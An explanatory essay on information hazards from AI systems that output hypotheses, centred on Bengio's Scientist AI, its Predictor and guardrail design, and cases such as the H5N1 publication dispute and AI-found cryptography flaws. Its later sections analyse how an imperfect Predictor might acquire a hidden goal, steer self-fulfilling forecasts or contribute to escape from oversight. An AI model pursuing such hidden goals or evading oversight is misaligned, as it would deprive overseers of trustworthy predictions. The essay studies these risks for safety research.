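# Information hazards from AI systems that output scientific hypotheses rather than actions

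## Theory samplers, Scientist AI and information hazards

A theory sampler is an AI system that draws hypotheses to explain a body of data, each with a probability proportional to how credible it is given that data. If asked why a crop failed, for example, it would return a candidate explanation, and over many draws the better-supported explanations would come up more often. Some AI safety researchers prefer such systems to AI agents, which choose actions to reach goals. A prominent proposal is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that models the world, estimates how probable answers are, and has no goals of its own.

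The case for Scientist AI starts with the dangers of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a highly capable agent may come to deceive people, resist shutdown or gather power, because these things help with almost any goal. A Scientist AI would only explain and predict, so it would have no such motive. But people could still use its explanations for their own goals. A correct hypothesis about how a disease spreads could help a doctor contain an outbreak, or help someone else start one. Philosophers and safety researchers call this kind of danger an information hazard.

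### Weighing theories against data

A theory sampler rests on Bayes' rule, which combines two numbers for every theory. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data that actually turned up. Multiplying the two, and then rescaling so that the results for all theories add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each theory after taking the data into account:

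posterior(theory) ∝ prior(theory) × likelihood(data, given the theory)

Bengio and colleagues take up an idea for setting the prior that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, which is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. The prior therefore depends on the language in which the theories are written, and how to choose that language remains an open question.

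For example, suppose a coin lands heads four times in a row, and the only two theories are that it is fair and that it has heads on both sides. If the two-headed theory takes three more bits to state, its prior is one eighth of the other's, so the priors are 8/9 for the fair coin and 1/9 for the two-headed one. The likelihood of four heads is 1/16 under the fair-coin theory and 1 under the two-headed theory. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 1/18 and 2/18, so the posteriors are 1/3 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the two-headed one. The two-headed theory was eight times less likely than the fair-coin theory before the tosses and is twice as likely after them, but a tail on the fifth toss would rule it out.

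People usually want an answer to a question more than they want a theory. The posterior predictive supplies that answer by averaging the theories' predictions, each weighted by its theory's posterior probability. For example, the probability that the next toss is heads is 1/2 under the fair-coin theory and 1 under the two-headed theory. With posterior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the weighted average is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, which is the right probability for someone who does not yet know which theory is true.

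Bengio and colleagues see a safety advantage in this averaging. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well, and ordinary training methods allow a neural network to rely entirely on one of them. If only one of two such explanations implies that a certain action would hurt people, a system that relies on the other will report no danger, while a system that averages over both will still assign the harm some probability.

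### Sampling in proportion to a score

One can do the sum by hand for two theories, but nobody can list every theory that a language can express, so nobody can compute the total needed for rescaling. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids the need for this total. It is a neural network that builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score. For a theory sampler, the score is the prior times the likelihood, so it depends only on the theory being scored and the data.

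The "flow" in the name comes from an analogy with water running through branching pipes. Every half-built object is a junction, every finished object is an outlet, and the network learns how much water runs along each pipe. Training enforces two conditions. The inflow at each junction must equal the outflow, and the flow at each outlet must equal the score of the object there. Training does this by building objects, measuring how far the flows along the way violate these conditions, and adjusting the network to reduce the mismatch. Once the conditions hold everywhere, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its flow produces each object with probability proportional to its score. In the coin example, the outlets have scores of 1/18 and 2/18, so one third of the water runs towards "fair" and two thirds towards "two-headed". The total score doesn't have to be supplied beforehand,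 because training finds it as the flow into the first junction.

A network trained to maximise the same score would learn to answer "two-headed" every time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, usually aims to maximise a score, and it can settle on one locally good solution and ignore the rest. A network that samples in proportion to the score would still answer "fair" in one draw out of three, in line with the evidence. This is better for a scientist with inconclusive data. It also means that someone who keeps drawing from a theory sampler sees a range of plausible theories, including less likely ones.

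No one knows how far the method will scale. Researchers have used GFlowNets to sample causal models approximately from the posterior, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this work is limited to theories that cover a single domain and have descriptions short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

### Scientist AI in its 2025 form

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and outputs a posterior over theories that would explain them, which makes it a theory sampler in the strict sense. Its theories are causal models made of logical statements in ordinary or formal language, and they may include unobserved causes. The inference machine takes a question, some context and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It is a neural network that approximates the posterior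 predictive, since averaging exactly over every theory is infeasible.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because they expect that describing how the world works takes far less information than working out what follows from it. In the board game Go, for example, the rules fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. Real observations would then be needed only to determine the theories. After that, the world model could generate as many simulated examples as the available computers allow, and the inference machine could learn from them, including examples of rare and dangerous situations that hardly ever appear in real data.

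Scientist AI is meant to be non-agentic, that is, to have no goals of its own and not to choose outputs for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to a system. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only "actions" would be probabilities, and its training would aim to leave it with no preference about how events turn out. Each query has a single correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system would have no latitude to pick an answer for an ulterior purpose. A real network only approximates that ideal, and much of the research plan deals with the difference.

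The paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI. The system could speed up science by proposing hypotheses and helping to design experiments, vet the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and help people build even more capable systems safely. The more modest short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and to use it as a check on other systems while work on the full design continued.

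### The 2026 version

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rebuilt the design around one component, the Predictor, and put much more emphasis on its training data. Before training, a step called contextualisation rewrites the source material to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematical statements enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a particular source made a particular claim at a particular time.

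*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates the point with Ptolemy, who wrote, falsely, that the Sun revolves around the Earth. A contextualised dataset records that he wrote this and leaves the truth of the claim to be settled by weighing the evidence. A system trained on such data would learn a good deal from a million web pages declaring the Earth flat about the people who write them, but it need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape. Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualisation has to achieve but have not yet supplied a finished algorithm.

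The Predictor trains on this dataset. It takes a statement and some context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, according to *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the system. The posterior ranged over theories in 2025, but in 2026 it ranges over ways of assigning "true" or "false" to an enormous collection of statements. A theory is now a set of such statements that together account for what people have observed.

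Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in a narrower sense than usual, meaning that its answers depend on the data, the prior and the type of model, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power. To make the Predictor honest in this sense, they require consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a model for the real-world effects of its outputs. They argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

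When a question is too hard for a quick estimate, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on it. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and the system averages over several sampled sets of them. For example, a network's immediate guess about whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be poor, but a proof sketch may justify much more confidence because the Predictor can assess each step.

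Hypotheses therefore now come from the Explainer, though it does not have to be a perfect theory sampler. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two parts the generator and the estimator, accept that the generator may occasionally produce a misleading argument, as long as the estimator evaluates it neutrally. The estimator assesses whether a hypothesis is true, so it should filter out false hypotheses by giving them a low probability but let true ones through regardless of how they could be used.

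The Scaffold is ordinary program code that calls the Predictor and decides whether to release its answer to the user. Before deciding, it can run an output guardrail, which compares the predicted harm of answering with that of not answering. When the Scaffold withholds an answer, which is called abstention, it returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

The 2025 system would show people theories and probabilities with a summary of the reasons, and would let them ask for the justification of each step. In the 2026 design, the basic output is a probability, and the system can attach an explanation trace, which lists the intermediate statements that the Explainer proposed. Bengio and colleagues include the trace so that people can inspect the reasoning. It also contains the most information. A theory or a trace can include an idea that is new to the reader, while a probability alone is informative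 only to someone who already had the hypothesis to ask about.

### Where the work stands

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed funding that LawZero (2026) put at up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), a report in the technology outlet BetaKit, the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

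Scientist AI is not yet finished, so claims about its safety are still claims about a design. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article of November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that look too risky. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. They also expect that society will have to restrict and regulate access to Scientist AI, because people could misuse it even if it lacks agency.

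### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard account of how knowledge itself can be dangerous in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition excludes harm from false information, as when a patient takes a carcinogenic drug believing it is safe. Bostrom also excludes a dictator's order to invade a country, because it causes harm as a command and not as a piece of knowledge.

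Three of the information hazards in Bostrom's catalogue matter most for a system that outputs hypotheses. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that creates risk even without the details, because a capable person can fill them in. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public, and so saves an adversary the search.

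Because information hazards are restricted to true information, greater accuracy can make them worse in Scientist AI, even though it normally improves safety by misleading fewer people. A malicious reader can do more with a correct hypothesis than with a wrong one. A theory sampler's output can also be hazardous when it is uncertain, since a theory with a posterior probability of one third may well be true, and a determined reader can test it. The term "hazardous hypothesis" therefore covers any hypothesis, proven or not, whose disclosure would materially raise the probability of serious harm.

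Most worries about AI agents are that a system will do something its makers never intended. A Scientist AI could work exactly as intended, with calibrated probabilities, clear explanations and no goals, and still give a hazardous hypothesis to someone ready to act on it. This raises the question of what "safe" means for a system whose only output is knowledge.

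## How a correct hypothesis can do harm by being stated

### Actions, plans and hypotheses

Suppose someone gives an AI system a problem about a locked safe. The system could take an action, an output that changes the world directly, by turning the dial and opening the door. It could write a plan, a set of steps towards a goal that someone still has to carry out, such as instructions for entering the building at night and opening the safe. Or it could state a hypothesis, a claim about how the world is, such as that the combination is probably 41-7-23. The hypothesis contains no goal and recommends nothing, but both a burglar and an owner who has forgotten the combination would find it useful.

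The case for Scientist AI relies on the view, held by Bengio and colleagues, that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. This is plausible as a claim about what the system itself will do, since a system that only states the combination to a safe never opens it. But hypotheses vary greatly in how much work a person must do to turn them into a plan. Anyone can use the combination at once, but someone who learns that the safe's bolts are made of a certain alloy still has most of the work to do. Some of Scientist AI's outputs would also be plans already, since an experimental design is a set of steps towards a goal, even if the goal is only to learn something.

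### From a statement to a catastrophe

A hypothesis causes a catastrophe only if someone reads it, works out what it makes possible, gathers the money, skills and materials to act on it, and then acts before anyone stops them. Four conditions must hold for this to happen: the hypothesis is true, it is new to the reader, it is usable, and the reader is both willing and able to act on it. Because all four are necessary, a safeguard that reliably removes any one of them is enough to prevent this kind of harm.

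A hypothesis must be true to do harm in this way, because a false one usually wastes the time of whoever acts on it. It can do harm before anyone has proved it.

Whether a hypothesis is new depends on what the reader already knows, which may be much less than what scientists know. A fact from an old journal can be new to almost everyone who might misuse it. Even if an attacker would have found the same fact a year later, stating it now brings the danger forward by a year, and defenders may need that year to prepare.

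A finding can be true and new but unusable. On 30 November 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and it published the papers. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin judged the attack to be of little practical relevance to anyone without "a quantum computer noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Other findings become usable later. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades from now, once someone has found a method, and Bellovin notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

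The last condition depends heavily on how many people see the answer. Suppose that one reader in a million has both the will and the means to cause a disaster with a certain hypothesis. If the system shows it to one reader picked at random, the chance of reaching such a person is one in a million. If it shows it to a million readers picked at random, the chance of reaching at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

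or 63%. The same sentence is therefore far more dangerous in a public chatbot than in a tool that ten vetted laboratories share.

### Why the probability is hazardous too

The probability attached to a hypothesis can be dangerous even when the hypothesis is familiar. Suppose someone wants to know which of 1,000 candidate mechanisms produces a certain effect, and exactly one is right. Each trial tests one candidate, and the searcher can run only ten trials. If all the candidates are equally likely, the chance of finding the right one is 10/1,000, or 1%.

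Now suppose that a theory sampler correctly gives one candidate a probability of 0.5. The other 999 share the remaining 0.5, so each has about 0.0005. If the searcher tries the most probable candidate first and then any nine of the others, the chance of success is 0.5 + 9 × 0.0005, or about 50%. The searcher already had this list of mechanisms, but the sampler's probabilities make success about fifty times more likely.

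| Trials the searcher can afford | Success if all candidates are equally likely | Success if one candidate has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% |
| 500 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The probabilities help most when the searcher can run only a few trials. A government programme that could test all 1,000 candidates would find the mechanism with or without them, but they would cut the average number of trials from about 500 to about 250. A small group with money for one or two trials would go from almost no chance of finding the mechanism to an even chance. This matters because many of the people who would like to cause a catastrophe lack the resources for a long search. Bostrom's attention hazard also saves an adversary part of the search.

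Low probabilities are also informative. If the sampler could only rule out 900 of the candidates and left the other 100 equally likely, ten trials would have a 10% chance of success.

This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about half of the hypotheses given a probability of 0.5 turn out to be true. Suppose a worse sampler also gave its favourite a probability of 0.5, but its favourites were right only one time in a hundred. Ten trials would then succeed about 2% of the time. Replacing it with the well-calibrated sampler would raise this to 50%, whatever the searcher wanted the answer for. The probabilities must also be far from equal to help a searcher, since a sampler with no evidence could give every candidate a probability of 0.001 and still be perfectly calibrated. Scientists want the same thing, so better calibration makes an informative sampler both more useful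 and more hazardous.

A user could still estimate the probabilities if the numbers were hidden, because in twenty draws the most probable candidate would come up about ten times, while each of the others would rarely appear more than once. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, a user could take the list of candidates from a textbook or an ordinary chatbot and ask the Predictor about each one.

### The dispute over H5N1 research

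Long before AI could produce dangerous findings, scientists had to decide how much of such findings to publish. In late 2011, the journals *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. Both papers described experiments that made the virus transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

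Researchers disagreed even about how deadly H5N1 was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 340 deaths among 577 laboratory-confirmed cases by January 2012. The virologist Peter Palese objected that such figures overstated the death rate because they left out infected people with no symptoms, while other researchers defended rates of 30% to 80%.

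The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board had no legal power over publication, so it could only advise. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's members voted unanimously in December 2011 to recommend that the journals publish neither paper in full and remove the key information others would need to repeat the experiments. Their main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk.

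By then the central finding was already public. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams, had announced at a flu conference that his experiment had produced an airborne strain. In Bostrom's terms, this was an idea hazard, because showing that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and to succeed. Removing details from the papers could not undo the announcement, but it could make the finding harder to use. The board also wanted the full details to go only to people with a legitimate need for them.

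The board changed its advice within a few months. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts with more information about how well the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, this was partly because the members had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, also said that they "couldn't make redaction work", because no good international mechanism existed for getting the details to those who needed them, and no agency was willing to create one.

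The H5N1 work also carried a risk that a theory sampler would not, since the experiments created viruses that could escape from a laboratory. But the case still suggests that hazardous knowledge is hard to judge. The board's members were experts who had the full manuscripts and months to think, and they still went from unanimous opposition to majority support. An automated check on a theory sampler would have to judge hypotheses that no expert had yet studied, and do so in the short time a user is willing to wait. The reversal also shows that if part of an answer is withheld, someone has to decide who may see the rest and then deliver it to them.

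### A drug-design generator turned towards toxicity

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company described an experiment with one of their own AI tools, which proposed new molecules. It normally favoured molecules that looked useful as medicines and avoided those that looked toxic. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, the researchers changed its objective to favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that scored above the threshold they had set. Some matched known chemical weapons, which suggested that the scores reflected real toxicity. The researchers wrote that in decades of designing molecules they had never considered how someone might misuse the work.

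The experiment shows that a small change can turn a beneficial generator into a harmful one, but a theory sampler could be dangerous without any change to its objective. The drug-design tool's objective penalised toxicity until a person changed it, and a developer could guard against that by locking the objective or restricting who can edit it. A theory sampler's score takes no account of danger, so the sampler could return a hazardous hypothesis to someone who used it as its designers intended, by giving it data on poisonings and asking for an explanation.

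Nobody made or tested the 40,000 listed molecules for the study, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were correct. To turn the list into a weapon, an attacker would have had to choose a molecule, manufacture it, and find a way to use it. Well-calibrated probabilities would have made choosing much easier but manufacturing no easier. How much a hypothesis adds to the danger therefore depends on which step is holding the attacker back.

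### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In one case, AI systems found the hazardous knowledge. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they restricted access to the findings.

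An attacker could still learn a good deal from what they did publish. Most importantly, an attacker would know that the weaknesses existed, so a search for them would not be futile. Two teams had found weaknesses separately, which suggested that another group with a comparable model could do the same. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so an attacker could ignore bugs in particular programs. The statement also ruled out the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies were also moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, which showed how seriously they took the problem.

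The statement named none of the 1,000 mechanisms but changed the probabilities of many. Outside confirmation changed them too. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

Outsiders had worked out even more before the companies spoke. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to move faster to the new standards. The advice had to list the algorithms to replace, because operators could not follow it otherwise. On the same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the list with the agency's earlier recommendations and identified one widely used family of algorithms as probably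 broken or much weaker than people had thought. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion on SMBlog a day later. He also noticed that the NSA still accepted a well-known older algorithm, and inferred that the AI systems had probably made no progress against it.

Bostrom had anticipated this problem in general terms, arguing that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report of 7 December that supported the outsiders' reading by naming the same family. According to that report, which appeared two days after the companies declined to give exact dates, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI had replicated it in November.

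None of this gave anyone a working attack. The government's assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread" threat could mean, as Valsorda suggests, that the attack is barely practical and few organisations could afford to run it. If so, withholding the methods still protected people, and few readers could have used them anyway. But Valsorda also warns that attacks only get better.

The announcements also did harm without any attacker. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was. A US official felt the need to say that people didn't have to hoard food. The four conditions describe how knowledge leads to deliberate misuse, so they miss the harm people do to themselves or others when they act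 on true but incomplete information.

Withholding a method may also protect people for less time than its owners hope. In March 2026 Google researchers reported that a future quantum computer could break a common type of encryption with about a twentieth of the qubits, or units of quantum information, that experts had thought necessary. They kept the crucial part of the algorithm secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead offered a zero-knowledge proof that they had it, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it.

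This comes close to a pure case of hazardous probability. Anyone who accepted the proof became almost certain that an attack needing fewer resources existed, but learned very little about how it worked. The paper acknowledges that the wording of the claim revealed two facts about the method. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that the first version of the proof could be used to prove false claims, and that Google corrected it in April.

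The secret did not last, and Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, later said they had not expected the proofs to survive the year. The hidden circuits used the same basic parts as other quantum circuits, so techniques for improving one inevitably improved the others. By September, Bischoff was calling the attempt at secrecy a failure. Much of the necessary knowledge was already public, so the proof may have mattered most as a signal that combining it would be worth the effort.

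A refusal can also signal which hypothesis is dangerous. Bostrom warns that efforts to hide an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that it is worth having. Suppose a user asks a system about 1,000 mechanisms, and it answers about all but one. If the system refuses only when an answer would be dangerous, the user has learned which mechanism to try first.

### Statements and the people who use them

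Some people would object that the burglar who robs the safe and the attacker who breaks the encryption do the harm in these cases, not the statements they used. Most people blame whoever chose to do the harm, and they don't hold a chemistry teacher responsible for a bomb that a former pupil builds. Treating true statements as dangerous could also justify a lot of censorship, because almost any part of science could be misused. On this view, the law should deal with people who misuse knowledge, and the developer of a theory sampler has done enough if the sampler's answers are correct.

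The objection has force as a view about blame, but a safety case concerns risk. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It has to account for what will happen once people start using the system, including predictable choices by people other than the developer. Drug companies put child-resistant caps on medicine bottles because some children will try to open them, even if an adult should have been watching them. Similarly, a system's answer can be one of the causes of an attack even if the attacker deserves all the blame.

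US research policy already takes this approach. Its definition of "dual-use research of concern", which Epstein quotes, covers research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge that others could directly misapply to threaten public health or safety. Research can meet this definition even though someone else would commit the misuse. The words "reasonably" and "directly" also reduce the worry about censorship, because they exclude most far-fetched routes from a discovery to a disaster.

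It is harder to say what a developer can reasonably anticipate when the hypothesis doesn't exist yet. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 studies, argued that research on dangerous pathogens often has unanticipated results, which makes its risks and benefits difficult to assess accurately. The problem is worse for a system that is supposed to propose theories nobody has thought of. But a developer can foresee a kind of misuse without foreseeing the particular hypothesis. If a million strangers can ask a system about pathogens, the developer can safely predict that a few of them will have bad intentions. The developer can also examine each answer before anyone reads it, whereas an agency that funds research must decide before the results exist.

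The objection still helps identify where protection might go. If the danger lies in what certain people would do, a developer can reduce it by controlling who gets to ask. The biosecurity board hoped to do this with the H5N1 details, and Anthropic and OpenAI did it with their cryptographic findings. In a safety case, the developer can give credit for these controls when there is evidence that they work. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that some readers will act on what they learn.

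## Whether the argument from non-agency covers hazardous knowledge

The safety case for Scientist AI comes from two papers. The 2025 paper argues informally about what makes an AI system an agent, and the 2026 paper proves a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. Both mainly concern misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers never intended. A hazardous hypothesis can do harm without any misalignment, so it is worth checking whether each premise still offers protection when the danger comes from a true answer.

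### The three pillars of agency

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI system needs affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, the three "pillars of agency", to escape human control. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has intelligence but no affordances. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program that learns from examples how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no such preference, but it would gain one if its designers made every cat count double.

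Because dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of them would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Scientist AI keeps its intelligence and restricts the other two for redundancy.

Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an AI system can cause serious harm, other than by mistake, only if it has both the capability and the intention to do so. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.) Capabilities will probably keep growing, so Bengio wants to remove the intention by modeling AI systems on the laws of physics, which have no preference about how the world turns out.

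Suppose a user wants to start an epidemic, and a Scientist AI correctly explains what makes a certain disease spread. The user has the goal and the means to act, perhaps including a laboratory, and the system supplies the intelligence. Together they have all three pillars of agency, although the system alone has little more than one. People have built bombs using their knowledge of the laws of physics, which have no intentions either.

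Bengio and colleagues (2025) note that even a system that only answers questions affects the world through its users, and they list the design of biological weapons among the possible misuses of Scientist AI. Even if their argument from non-agency is entirely correct, it offers no protection against such misuse, because it concerns loss of control over the system and not what people do with its answers.

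Intelligence is the only pillar whose removal would reduce the information hazard. A system that knows only about crop diseases cannot reveal a flaw in an encryption standard. The 2025 paper suggests that such narrow systems may be enough for much scientific work, because most investigations stay within one field. But a narrow system for virologists would still need to know the dangerous parts of virology.

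The larger system may also acquire goals. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. LawZero is also working on agentic versions, and according to the notes for an interview by Robert Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Even if he is right, the predictor inside the agent would contain the same hazardous knowledge.

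### One correct answer to each query

A system with a hidden goal can pursue it through its answers only if it has some choice about what to answer. Forecasts sometimes offer this choice. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, savers may empty their accounts and make it fail, whereas an announcement that the bank is sound may keep it sound. Either forecast would then come true, so the forecaster could pick the one it preferred without being wrong.

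In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to remove this freedom by giving each query exactly one correct probability. This fails when a query's premise is contradictory, because the probability of an answer given a premise is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the premise. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. They therefore want the system to reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises. In the 2026 design, if several forecasts would each come true once released, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

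The Predictor's design prevents it from choosing a harmful answer over an equally correct harmless one. This doesn't help with a hazardous hypothesis, because the only correct answer is the harmful one. If the evidence supports a dangerous mechanism with a probability of 0.9, a perfectly trained Predictor returns 0.9 no matter who is asking. A human expert who knew the same thing could be vague or change the subject. The design denies the Predictor that discretion because a system with hidden goals could abuse it.

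A theory sampler must return hazardous theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues count it as a safety advantage that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities, but the added computing power also helps an attacker who is waiting for the right theory.

### Training that ignores consequences

Real training will produce imperfect Predictors, and one of them could acquire a goal. To make this unlikely, Bengio and colleagues require in the 2026 paper that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes subtler feedback, such as releasing several versions of a Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often, because a version could score well by making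 the world easier to predict.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. If publishing a forecast would cause a bank run, training can penalise the Predictor for failing to foresee the run but not for causing it.

Formally, consequence invariance is a symmetry under relabellings of the possible futures that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

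A simplified version of the paper's example shows what this achieves. A counter starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The higher the probability the Predictor publishes for a step to the right, the more likely that step becomes. A Predictor with a hidden goal of moving the counter to +5 would favour "right" when the counter was below +5 and "left" when it was above. Swapping left and right gives a Predictor that aims for −5. A Predictor that stays the same under the swap must therefore favour both targets equally, so it cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point.

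The symmetry does not protect against a Predictor that always steers the counter back to zero, because that Predictor is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed as queries, which they have not analysed.

The gap is wider for hazardous knowledge because the relabelling applies only to the future. Facts such as how a virus spreads or where an encryption method is weak are already fixed. Consequence-invariance therefore does not restrict what the Predictor reports about them, and most hazardous hypotheses concern facts of this kind.

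Developers can train an ordinary chatbot to refuse dangerous questions by rewarding it for refusing. They could not do this to the Predictor, because its training must not penalise an answer for its predicted consequences, such as helping a poisoner. This rule forbids even a preference for avoiding harm, because a Predictor that adjusted its answers to prevent harm would be choosing them for their effects, and nobody could then take its estimates of harm at face value. All the protection against dangerous truths therefore has to come from outside the Predictor, from the guardrail and from controls on who may use the system.

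### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Even if training never favours dangerous Predictors, it could still produce one by accident if they were common. The central theorem of the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They then compare a world in which the Predictor runs behind its guardrail with one in which the system abstains from every question. The Predictor counts as dangerous if running it raises the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen safety threshold. (An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.) A threshold of 0.7, for example, would allow the system to roughly double the odds of the event.

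Training scores each Predictor by how far its answers are from the honest posterior. This score is called the loss, and only a perfect Predictor has a loss of zero. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and prove that, at every step of training,

probability of obtaining a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. After training, the dangerous share within each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the overall share, however training spreads the Predictors across the bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is initially dangerous in every band, and training can multiply that share by at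 most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

It is difficult to show that C_bad and R_shell are small, since nobody can compute either directly. The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could only concentrate on them by coincidence. The argument for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require a Predictor to make many coordinated errors, or very large ones.

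The paper illustrates the second argument with a Scientist AI that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy to begin with. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe, and that one Predictor in 100 would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 of them would be

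(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

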